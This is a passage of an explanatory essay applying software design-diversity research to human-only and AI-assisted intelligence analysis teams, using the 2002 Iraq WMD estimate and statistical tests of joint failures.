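Knight and Leveson generated their test cases at random, but a government planning an attack can choose what foreign analysts see. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) examined whether the software models still apply when someone causes failures on purpose, using the example of a pair of intrusion detection systems, which are programs that monitor a computer network for signs of attack. Littlewood and Miller's formula for joint failures still works, because the defender does not know which attack will come next. But the attackers control how often each kind of attack occurs, so a pair of systems that did well against last year's attacks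 may do badly if attackers switch to a kind that both tend to miss.

The danger depends on whether the two channels have the same weaknesses. In the earlier example, two similar teams each had a 50 per cent chance of being wrong on the same hard tenth of questions, and both were wrong on 2.5 per cent of all questions. An opponent who could make every question a hard one would raise that joint error rate to 25 per cent. If the teams found different questions hard, the opponent could not raise the rate above 1 per cent, because any question hard for one team would be easy for the other.

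The similar teams' failures would be statistically independent if every question were equally hard, even though they would fail together ten times as often as before. An opponent is more likely to concentrate deception on a few important questions. If most other questions are easy, this makes difficulty more uneven and should raise the correlation between failures.

Whether a second channel makes deception harder depends on what the opponent has to do to fool it. Littlewood and Strigini compare this to attacking a group of servers. The attacker has to repeat the work for each server if each has its own password, but extra servers add almost no work if they all have the same defect. Similarly, a planted informant whose reports go to two teams can fool both with one deception. If one team relies on satellite images and the other on intercepted calls, the opponent needs two deceptions that fit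 together.

An opponent might also concentrate on deceiving one team. If the AI-assisted team used a model that anyone can buy, the opponent could test deceptions on a copy of it, but could not rehearse against the human-only team in the same way. The opponent would then be more likely to choose deceptions that fool the model. If people tended to see through these, the two teams' failures might be less correlated. This is a conjecture, and a competent deceiver would also try to fool the people.

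An agency could not rely on past results to find out. Littlewood and Strigini thought statistical extrapolation to one-off attacks by hostile governments would be close to impossible.

### One source and a hundred reports

In the 2002 estimate, the agencies expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They based this largely on reports that Iraq was making them in mobile facilities, and nearly all of those reports came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and would not let the Americans do so. It passed his account to the Pentagon's human intelligence service, the Defense HUMINT Service, which sent the other agencies almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

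After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons and found no evidence of mobile facilities for making biological agents. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports as fabrications in May 2004.

The estimate attributed the claim to multiple sources. Three other people had described mobile facilities, but each had provided only one report. The CIA and a foreign service had judged one of the three to be a fabricator months earlier, but Defense HUMINT never recalled his report, so it ended up in the estimate. Another of the three retracted his story in 2003.

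Several agencies made the same error because they relied on the same source. Another agency reading the same reports would probably have reached the same wrong answer.

Analysts did have some evidence against Curveball's account. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile units used. Analysts set this aside because the rest of his account seemed plausible and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. In April 2002, a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it was inclined to believe much of what he said. According to the WMD Commission, analysts should have been more sceptical, but gave his reports too much weight because the reports confirmed what they already believed.

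A representative of the service questioning Curveball had told the CIA's operations officers, who handle human sources, that he might be inventing his story. At a meeting in December 2002, one of these officers argued that nobody had checked him adequately and that the agency should not rely on him. An analyst from the CIA's weapons centre replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. Her view seems to have prevailed, partly because the official who called the meeting regarded her as the expert on the case.

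The second channel in this dispute had different information and was right, but adjudication failed. The participants disagree about how far up the agency the warnings went. The warnings did not reach Secretary of State Colin Powell, who presented the claim to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003.

### The aluminium tubes

The agencies also investigated whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Their main evidence was that it had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. These could have served as rotors in centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, or as casings for small artillery rockets. This time the evidence was real. The agencies had samples of the tubes but disagreed about what they were for.

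| | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Yes | Yes |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Yes | Yes |
| National Security Agency | Yes | Yes |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Yes | Yes |
| Department of Energy | No | Yes |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | No | Not convinced |
| Iraq Survey Group, after the war | No | No |

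A majority vote among these six agencies would have given the wrong answer to both questions.

The government's main experts on nuclear technology, at the Department of Energy, thought the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick to make good centrifuges. The centrifuge that Iraq had built before the Gulf War could enrich uranium four to five times as fast as one made from these tubes, so Iraq would have needed at least 10,000 of the slower machines to produce one weapon a year. The tubes were also made of the same alloy and had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that the information available at the time had pointed to rockets.

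In this case, different expertise had the effect that forced diversity is meant to have. Specialists who knew how centrifuges work found it easier to answer a question that most agencies got wrong, even though both groups had the same tubes to examine.

Relevant expertise did not always help, though. The national experts on conventional weapons, at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, judged it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. The center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's existing rocket. The Department of Energy had published them in a report in August 2001, but the analysts said they never received it. In this instance, poor communication between channels helped cause a shared error rather than protect against one.

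The Army centre's mistaken opinion also made the CIA's analysts more confident in their own. One CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. Unlike a program, an analyst can ask for more evidence, but that helps little if managers think the question is settled.

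The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but still concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It cited Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and other equipment, the regrouping of Iraq's nuclear scientists, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Niger. The other agencies gave the Niger reports little weight. The department and the CIA reached the same wrong answer through different reasoning, much as two programs with unrelated bugs can fail on the same input.

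The department may also have been reluctant to dissent. Its analyst at the meetings on the estimate told the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. The analyst denied any political pressure, and the commission found no evidence that such pressure had influenced the agencies' assessments. But people can hesitate to disagree even when nobody is pressing them, and the software experiments are likely to understate this cause of correlation because programs have no such hesitation.

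### What one estimate cannot show

The Iraq estimate shows that a common source can mislead several agencies and that specialists can sometimes correct a majority, but it cannot show how often either happens. Commissions investigate notorious failures, not the many occasions when a single source was reliable or a dissenting agency was wrong. Measuring how much a second channel helps would require counting its successes and failures over many estimates, including forgotten ones.

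The agencies also did not work separately, as the programming teams in the software experiments did. Their representatives knew one another's positions and met to agree on a joint text. An isolated team might have shared fewer of the agencies' assumptions, but without its own centrifuge experts it would also have missed the Department of Energy's argument about the tubes.

The effect of shared sources is also hard to separate from the difficulty of the question. Other major intelligence services believed that Iraq had banned weapons too. At least one received Curveball's reports, but all of them faced a secretive government that had used chemical weapons and lied to inspectors. According to the Iraq Survey Group, only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to halt nuclear work and destroy weapons. A human-only channel with its own sources might have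 reached the same wrong conclusion because none of those sources knew the truth.

### Can a second channel make things worse?

Unlike programs, people may become careless because others are working alongside them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, each of which could apply to analysts.

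The first is that an added component can bring down the whole system. Institutional Investor's *Fail-Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* recounts two of Sagan's examples. An aircraft with two extra engines is less likely to lose all its power, but more likely to have an engine explode and destroy it. Hiring more bodyguards makes it more likely that one of them is an assassin. An extra team of analysts would give more people access to secrets. It could also spread a mistake to other teams, as the Army's rocket experts did when they reassured the CIA with a wrong opinion.

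Sagan's second reason is shirking, where people try less hard because they expect others to do the work. Something similar happened with Curveball. Defense HUMINT considered itself merely a "conduit" for his reports and left it to analysts to decide whether to believe him. A CIA division chief heard that Curveball might be a fabricator but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other sources for the same claim.

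Sagan also warned that people who feel protected may take greater risks. Officials might act sooner if they believed two independent teams had confirmed a threat, but their confidence would be misplaced if both teams had relied on the same report. The WMD Commission noticed a similar danger in the President's daily intelligence briefing, where repeated articles on a subject seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from one source.

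In a published reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepted that guards affect one another's performance but argued that this does not prove that extra guards do harm. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack, and each extra guard lowers everyone's chance by 15 percentage points, so with six guards each one's chance is zero. Bunn showed that the result changes greatly if each extra guard instead lowers everyone's chance by a fixed proportion.

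If each of n guards stops an attack with probability e, and their failures are independent, at least one guard stops it with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. This formula gives the following figures.

| Effect of each extra guard on everyone's effectiveness | One guard | Two | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 15 percentage points | 75% | 84% | 83% | 0% |
| Falls by 15 per cent of its value | 75% | 87% | 90% | 91% |
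| Falls by 5 per cent of its value | 75% | 92% | 97% | More than 99% |

The second guard helps in every row, even with Sagan's pessimistic numbers. If the guards fail independently, two would do worse than one only if shirking cut each guard's effectiveness from 75 per cent to below 50 per cent. Correlated failures leave less room for shirking. If one guard failed in 70 per cent of the attacks that the other missed, a fall to 64 per cent would cancel the benefit. A second team of analysts has a further disadvantage, because one guard can stop an attack alone, while a team that gets the answer right still has to convince officials.

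Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. Bunn found no public data on how strong shirking is among guards, and there seem to be none for analysts either. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system based on Sagan's ideas. Common-cause failures made extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse, but greater risk-taking did not make the system backfire. The simulation shows what follows from Sagan's assumptions but does not test whether they are true.

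Bunn also described how extra people can make each person more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run away from an attack because they expected to be outgunned, but might fight if there were more of them. A larger force can also require two people to be present wherever one traitor could cause a catastrophe. Analysts may likewise be more willing to dissent when others agree with them. The Department of Energy rejected the majority view of the tubes, as did the State Department's bureau, but it did not join the bureau in doubting that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. This is only one case, and the department had other reasons for its position.

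The Iraq case also includes an error that other organisations caught. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents that appeared to record a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon warned the other agencies that it doubted the documents were genuine. Analysts at the CIA's weapons centre did not obtain copies until months later, and the agency kept answering officials' questions without mentioning those doubts. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received the documents, it immediately concluded that they were forgeries. They contained forged signatures and misspelled words, and dated one meeting Wednesday 7 July 2000, although that day was a Friday.

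The bureau and the international agency provided useful redundancy because they examined evidence that the CIA could have examined itself and noticed what the CIA had missed. But the President had already referred to Iraq's search for African uranium in his January 2003 State of the Union address, and the CIA did not withdraw its reports until April, after the invasion had begun. The Department of Energy's experts and the CIA's operations officers had also raised well-founded objections before the war. In all three disputes, a second group noticed the problem in time, but those who relied on the evidence either overruled the group or did not hear its objections.

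## How could a human-only channel be made, and shown, to fail on different cases?

Besides keeping two teams apart, engineers who design protection systems for nuclear reactors often give the channels different things to measure, as with the temperature and pressure programs described earlier. They call this functional diversity, and the practice predates software. For example, a plant that backs up its power supply with batteries and a diesel generator is less exposed to any single cause of failure than one with two generators.

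*A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) reviewed such methods for the British nuclear industry. It found functional diversity attractive because a mistake in one channel's specification need not appear in the other's. But functional diversity does not guarantee independent failures, and *A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 1999) described claims of such a guarantee as rather unrealistic.

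The two channels still have a lot in common. If nobody knows how the reactor behaves in some rare condition, the instructions for both programs will be affected. Both programs may smooth their readings with the same kind of filter, and both programmers may make the same mistake in writing it. The programs may also run on the same type of processor. Littlewood and Strigini advise engineers to search for such links rather than assume there are none.

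For analysts, the nearest equivalent is two teams with different sources. The same wrong theory of how a foreign leader makes decisions could still mislead both teams.

### What forced diversity can and can't do

A manager can require two teams to use different languages, methods or sources, but this doesn't guarantee that they will fail on different cases. As Littlewood and Strigini describe it, the requirement has to make the teams prone to different mistakes, the mistakes have to leave different faults in the programs, and the faults have to cause failures on different cases. Any of these steps can fail. In the 1986 experiment, for example, some programs with apparently unrelated faults failed on the same inputs.

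Keeping teams apart works best against random slips and does little about a mistake that nearly everyone makes. If 90 per cent of teams would make it, two separate teams will both make it 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), which is only a small improvement. Nobody knows how many projects contain such mistakes, but where they exist, the only remedy is to change the task so that one team is less likely to make them.

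The source of the difficulty determines whether a manager can change the task that much. A new method won't remove difficulty that lies in the problem itself, but a different presentation may help if the difficulty comes partly from how the problem looks to the person solving it. Psychologists have found large effects of presentation. In one game, two players take turns choosing from nine numbers, and each tries to collect three that add up to 15. The game is mathematically identical to noughts and crosses, but people find it much harder. Littlewood and Strigini think the difficulty in any real project comes from some mix of the two sources.

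There is little direct evidence that forcing diversity works. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky (1999), in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, called the evidence anecdotal. Each experiment had produced many versions of only one program, usually a small one, so a measure that helped there might not help elsewhere. Railway and aircraft manufacturers had used diverse software for years, but their published failure data showed only that the systems were very reliable, not how much of that reliability came from diversity.

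Some attempts to make versions fail on different cases have not worked. In one experiment that Littlewood and Strigini describe, programmers who had to write a control program in Prolog, a language based on logic, used it to imitate a conventional language. The requirement probably made their version worse without making it usefully different. In a 1995 experiment, choosing people with different problem-solving styles showed no benefit, although using different techniques did help. More recently, Ron and colleagues varied the vendor and programming language of their coding agents, but this had little effect on which cases the faulty programs got wrong.

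The mathematics gives somewhat firmer guidance. The earlier models favour pairing method A with method B when two As would be as reliable as two Bs. When one method is worse, whether to mix them depends on which cases it handles worse, as Popov and colleagues illustrate with an example that has two classes of case.

| | Share of cases | Chance that method A leaves a fault | Chance that method B leaves a fault |
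|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 70% | 1% | 10% |
| Class 2 | 30% | 5% | 3% |

A pair can fail on a class only if both programs have a fault there, and the probability of that can't exceed the smaller of their two chances. This sets an upper limit on the pair's probability of failure, however closely the two programs' faults are related:

Two As: 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 2.2%

Two Bs: 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 7.9%

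One of each: 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 1.6%

Method B is much worse overall, but the mixed pair has the lowest limit because B is better on class 2. These are only limits, so two As might do much better than 2.2 per cent. By the same reasoning, a human-only channel that is less accurate overall could still be the best one to pair with an AI-assisted channel if it is more reliable on some class of questions, such as those involving a new kind of deception. Nobody has yet shown that such a class exists.

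### When communication helps and when it hurts

The models in earlier sections assume that the teams work in complete isolation. Real teams receive the same corrections to the specification, the same test cases and the same changes of deadline. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extended the models to cover such common influences. Their formula adds a third term to Littlewood and Miller's:

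P(both channels fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) + E[Cov(θA, θB given the case)]

The new term reflects how far a common influence moves both channels' difficulty on a given case in the same direction.

In an invented example, two teams answer the same difficult question. Each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong if it has plenty of time and a 50 per cent chance if it is rushed. Half of all deadlines are rushed, so each team is wrong 30 per cent of the time overall in all three arrangements below.

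| How the deadlines are set | Chance that both teams are wrong |
|---|---|
| One deadline for both teams | 13% |
| A separate deadline for each, set at random | 9% |
| When one team is rushed, the other always has plenty of time | 5% |

Salako and Strigini call the move from the first row to the second "decoupling". It replaces one common influence with two separate ones that vary in the same way. They proved that if the teams otherwise work in the same way, decoupling never makes joint failures more likely on average. If the teams work differently, as a human-only and an AI-assisted channel would, the result still holds for any influence that consistently makes the work harder for both teams or easier for both, as a short deadline probably does.

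The third row shows that a manager can sometimes do better than complete separation by making sure that whatever hinders one team helps the other. In software, a manager might let both teams choose their own algorithms but step in if they choose the same one.

Removing a common influence is different from decoupling it. If a project drops the tests that both teams share without replacing them, the teams have less in common, but both programs may become worse.

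Salako and Strigini found no general rule for whether letting the teams talk to each other helps or hurts. Talking can correct a misunderstanding, which makes each team more accurate, but it can also spread one. Suppose that two isolated teams are each wrong on 20 per cent of questions, and that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 30 per cent of the time. Both are then wrong on 6 per cent of questions. If talking halves each team's error rate to 10 per cent but raises the 30 per cent to 50, both are wrong on 5 per cent, so talking has helped. If it halves the error rate but raises the 30 per cent to 80, both are wrong on 8 per cent, so talking has hurt. The break-even point is 60 per cent, and a manager has no theorem for predicting which side of it a particular conversation will fall on.

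Coordinators can send corrections to every team without allowing the teams to discuss the problem freely. In the NASA experiment, the coordinators answered each programmer's question by sending the question and the answer to every team, which risked spreading the questioner's view of the problem. Littlewood and Strigini recommend that coordinators first decide whether every team needs a correction, then issue it as a formal change to the specification, without the questioner's reasoning.

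Littlewood and Strigini also doubted Boeing's reason for rejecting diverse software on the 777. On another aircraft, the 7J7, the programmers had asked so many questions about the requirements that, according to Boeing, the exchange "irreparably undermined the independence of the three teams". Littlewood and Strigini replied that the questions had presumably improved the requirements, and therefore all three programs. If the managers had aimed for a reliable system instead of complete independence, they might have decided that three teams who talked were better than one.

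### Measures for two teams of analysts

There appears to be no trial of these measures with a human-only and an AI-assisted team, so the table is an inference from the software research, the mammography experiments and the Iraq case.

| Measure | Shared cause of failure it should reduce | Shared causes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Separately written questions | Wording that suggests an answer | Officials asking about the wrong subject |
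| Different sources | One false report that misleads both teams | A deception that reaches several sources; facts that no source knows |
| Different expertise | A gap in knowledge common to one profession | Evidence that neither team has |
| No AI in the human-only team's supply of information | An AI error that reaches both teams | Mistakes that people and AI systems make for their own reasons |
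| Answers recorded before the teams compare notes | One team adopting the other's answer | Everything the teams shared before they began |

Two people could separately write the questions from a short statement of what officials have to decide. One team might be asked to explain the past month's troop movements, and the other to list what a government planning an invasion would have done by now. Like the two forms of noughts and crosses, these tasks may lead people to different mistakes. The answers still have to be comparable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that different specifications for the same system need careful checking to make sure they require equivalent results. Both teams could finish by answering the same question, such as whether troops will cross the border before a given date.

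Dividing the sources means each team sees less and may make more mistakes. An agency could reduce this problem by asking each team to record an assessment based on its own sources, then a second one after seeing the rest of the evidence. The first assessments would show what the teams concluded before sharing evidence, and the second would give officials judgments based on all of it. The second assessments would be less useful as a check, since a false report could by then have reached both teams.

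An agency with only one or two experts on a subject faces a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a project with two specialist inspectors, each expert in a different aspect of the system. If each inspects only one program, the programs stay more distinct, but each may contain errors that the other inspector would have caught. If both inspect both programs, each program should improve, but the inspectors may pass the same way of thinking to both teams. If an agency has a single centrifuge specialist, it might be safer to let both teams send the specialist written questions through a coordinator, because a team without access to the specialist might make an elementary mistake.

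It is harder to keep AI out of a human-only team's information than to take away its chatbots. The reports the team reads may be machine-translated, or an AI system may have chosen which satellite images a person would look at. If that system drops the one important image, the human-only team and the team using AI both miss it. Similarly, two very different programs can fail together because they run on the same faulty processor. Littlewood and Strigini consider different hardware arguably the only form of diversity that is always necessary, because programmers usually have no other defence against such faults. An agency would need to trace where AI enters its information and give the human-only team some material that AI has neither processed nor selected.

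The last measure, which takes little effort, is for each team to record its answer, confidence and main reasons before it sees anything from the other. This applies to the AI system too, since a model that has read the human team's draft tends to repeat what is in it. It also rules out creating a human-only channel by asking an agency's AI-assisted analysts to reconsider a question without the tool. Littlewood and Strigini expected that a team writing both versions of a program would remember its first solution and repeat its mistakes.

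Because there is little evidence about which measures work best, Littlewood and Strigini suggest adopting every one that is cheap and has no obvious drawback, then spending the rest of the budget on the most serious remaining causes of shared failure. They warn that combining measures may not add their benefits together. Once two tasks are as different as they can usefully be, a further difference may only force one team to use a worse method.

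### Counting the questions that both teams get wrong

These measures give reasons to expect the two channels to fail on different cases, but only counting their shared failures can show whether they do. The procedure is the one Knight and Leveson used. Both channels answer the same questions without seeing each other's work. Once the truth is known, someone scores the answers and compares the number of questions both channels got wrong with the number expected by chance.

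Suppose that 500 questions have been resolved and each team got 34 wrong, an error rate of 6.8 per cent. If the failures are independent, the expected number of joint failures is 34 × 34 / 500, or about 2. If the teams find the same tenth of the questions hard, like the two similar teams in the earlier example, the expected number is about 13. The table shows how this figure changes with the number of questions and the overlap between those the teams find hard.

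| Share of one team's hard questions that are also hard for the other | 100 questions | 500 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| One in ten (independent failures) | 0.5 | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| Half | 1.4 | 6.9 | 28 |
| All | 2.5 | 13 | 51 |

With 500 questions, the agency might decide beforehand to treat six or more joint failures as evidence that the teams fail together. Independent teams would reach six by chance about 3 per cent of the time, while teams that found all the same questions hard would reach it about 99 per cent of the time. If the teams shared only half their hard questions, the test would miss the overlap about 30 per cent of the time. With only 100 questions, a comparably strict test would require three joint failures, and it would miss even complete overlap more than half the time.

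The agency can therefore use a test of this size to identify a bad pair of teams, but not to confirm that a pair is very good. Even if the teams had no joint failures in 500 questions, their true joint failure rate could be as high as 0.6 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), which is more than the 0.46 per cent that independence predicts. The agency would need roughly 6,000 questions to have a good chance of showing that two teams with no hard questions in common do better than independent ones.

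Officials will probably care more about how often the human-only team is right when the AI-assisted team is wrong, which can be calculated from the same data. If the human-only team shares 13 of the AI-assisted team's 34 errors, it is right on the other 21, or 62 per cent. Because 34 errors is a small sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 76 per cent. The other 466 questions don't affect this estimate, but they are needed to measure how often the human-only team raises a false objection.

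Researchers can save effort by mixing questions that the AI-assisted team is known to have got wrong with other questions. Alberdi and colleagues similarly gave readers a set of mammograms that included many cancers a computer program had missed. This works in medicine because the reader doesn't know what happened to the patient. Analysts often know how a past crisis ended, so the method would suit only obscure cases.

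The test would also need a third team to show whether working without AI made the difference, because two AI-assisted teams with different members and sources might also fail on different questions. Popov and colleagues describe the equivalent comparison for software, between many pairs of programs written in two languages and many pairs written in one. They considered it impractical because few such pairs exist and the conditions under which they were written vary so much. An agency could keep the conditions the same, but a difference between two kinds of pair is harder to detect than strong dependence in one. If the teams in one pair had all their hard questions in common and the teams in the other had half, the agency would probably need well over a thousand questions to tell the pairs apart reliably.

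### Why the mix of questions matters

The comparison with chance can mislead if the test contains the wrong mix of questions. For example, the two similar teams fail independently among the easy questions and among the hard ones, even though both are wrong on a quarter of the hard ones. The dependence appears only when the test includes both kinds.

The agency should therefore report the joint failure rate for each type of question, along with the ratio to chance. It should also try to match the test's mix of question types to the mix officials will face. Suppose that one test question in ten is hard but half of all crisis questions are. Both teams would then be wrong on 2.5 per cent of test questions but 12.5 per cent of crisis questions.

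Another reason test questions are likely to be too easy is that an agency needs to know the right answers. Events whose outcome became clear quickly may have been easier to judge from the start. Questions still in dispute years later can't go into the test, though some of them may have been the hardest.

A language model trained after a crisis may also have learned how it ended. If it had learned the answers to a random selection of questions, it would make fewer errors, but the ratio of joint failures to the rate expected by chance would not change much. However, famous surprises tend to be the questions that people got wrong at the time and that have been widely written about since. If the model had already learned half of the hard answers in the example, joint failures would fall from 2.5 to 1.3 per cent in the test, then return to 2.5 per cent in a new crisis. The test would therefore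 make the human-only team look like a better partner than it is.

The best defence is to ask about events that have not happened yet and wait for the outcomes. The agency would have to set the exact wording, the closing date and the rule for what counts as wrong before anyone answers. That rule should mark each answer right or wrong, because even unrelated forecasters can look alike when the errors in their probability forecasts are compared. Waiting makes the test slow. If each question took a team one working day, 500 questions would take about two years. The AI systems might change several times in that period, so a result from the first year might no longer apply to the systems in use in the second.

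### Crises are too rare to test on

Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to test a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Testing would take more than a million years to produce one failure with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

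Butler and Finelli also showed why a long test without joint failures can mislead. Suppose that each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and that two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failures. An engineer who concluded that the versions were independent would expect a majority vote to fail about 3 times in 100 million hours, but it would fail more than 300 times as often. For systems this reliable, an experiment can disprove an assumption of independence but can't confirm it.

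A test with hundreds of questions can measure error rates of a few per cent, and nobody expects analysts to be wrong only once in a billion times. But crises are rare. An agency that faced five a year, with one main question in each, would need a century to collect 500. It will have to use routine questions instead and assume that the two teams' errors overlap to the same extent in a crisis. That assumption is doubtful, since a crisis brings shorter deadlines, more deception and more pressure to agree, all of which can affect both teams at once. Exercises could reproduce the deadlines and some of the deception, and they would have an answer key because the organisers invent the scenario. However, the organisers also choose what makes the questions hard.

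Because joint software failures are rare, Popov and colleagues propose separate studies of the steps that lead to them, an approach that might also help here. Researchers would first ask whether a measure causes teams to make different kinds of mistake, and then whether those kinds of mistake cause failures on different cases. The first question is much easier to answer because every mistake counts, including those that only one team makes. In the 500-question test, the two teams would make 68 errors between them. Reviewers could sort these by cause, such as a false report, a misread question or a gap in technical knowledge, and see whether the causes differed between the human-only and AI-assisted teams.

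If both teams kept believing the same false reports, the agency would know it had to separate their sources, even after only a handful of joint failures. Errors with different causes would be encouraging but not conclusive, because Popov and colleagues found less evidence for the second step, and different mistakes can still lead two teams to the wrong answer on the same question.
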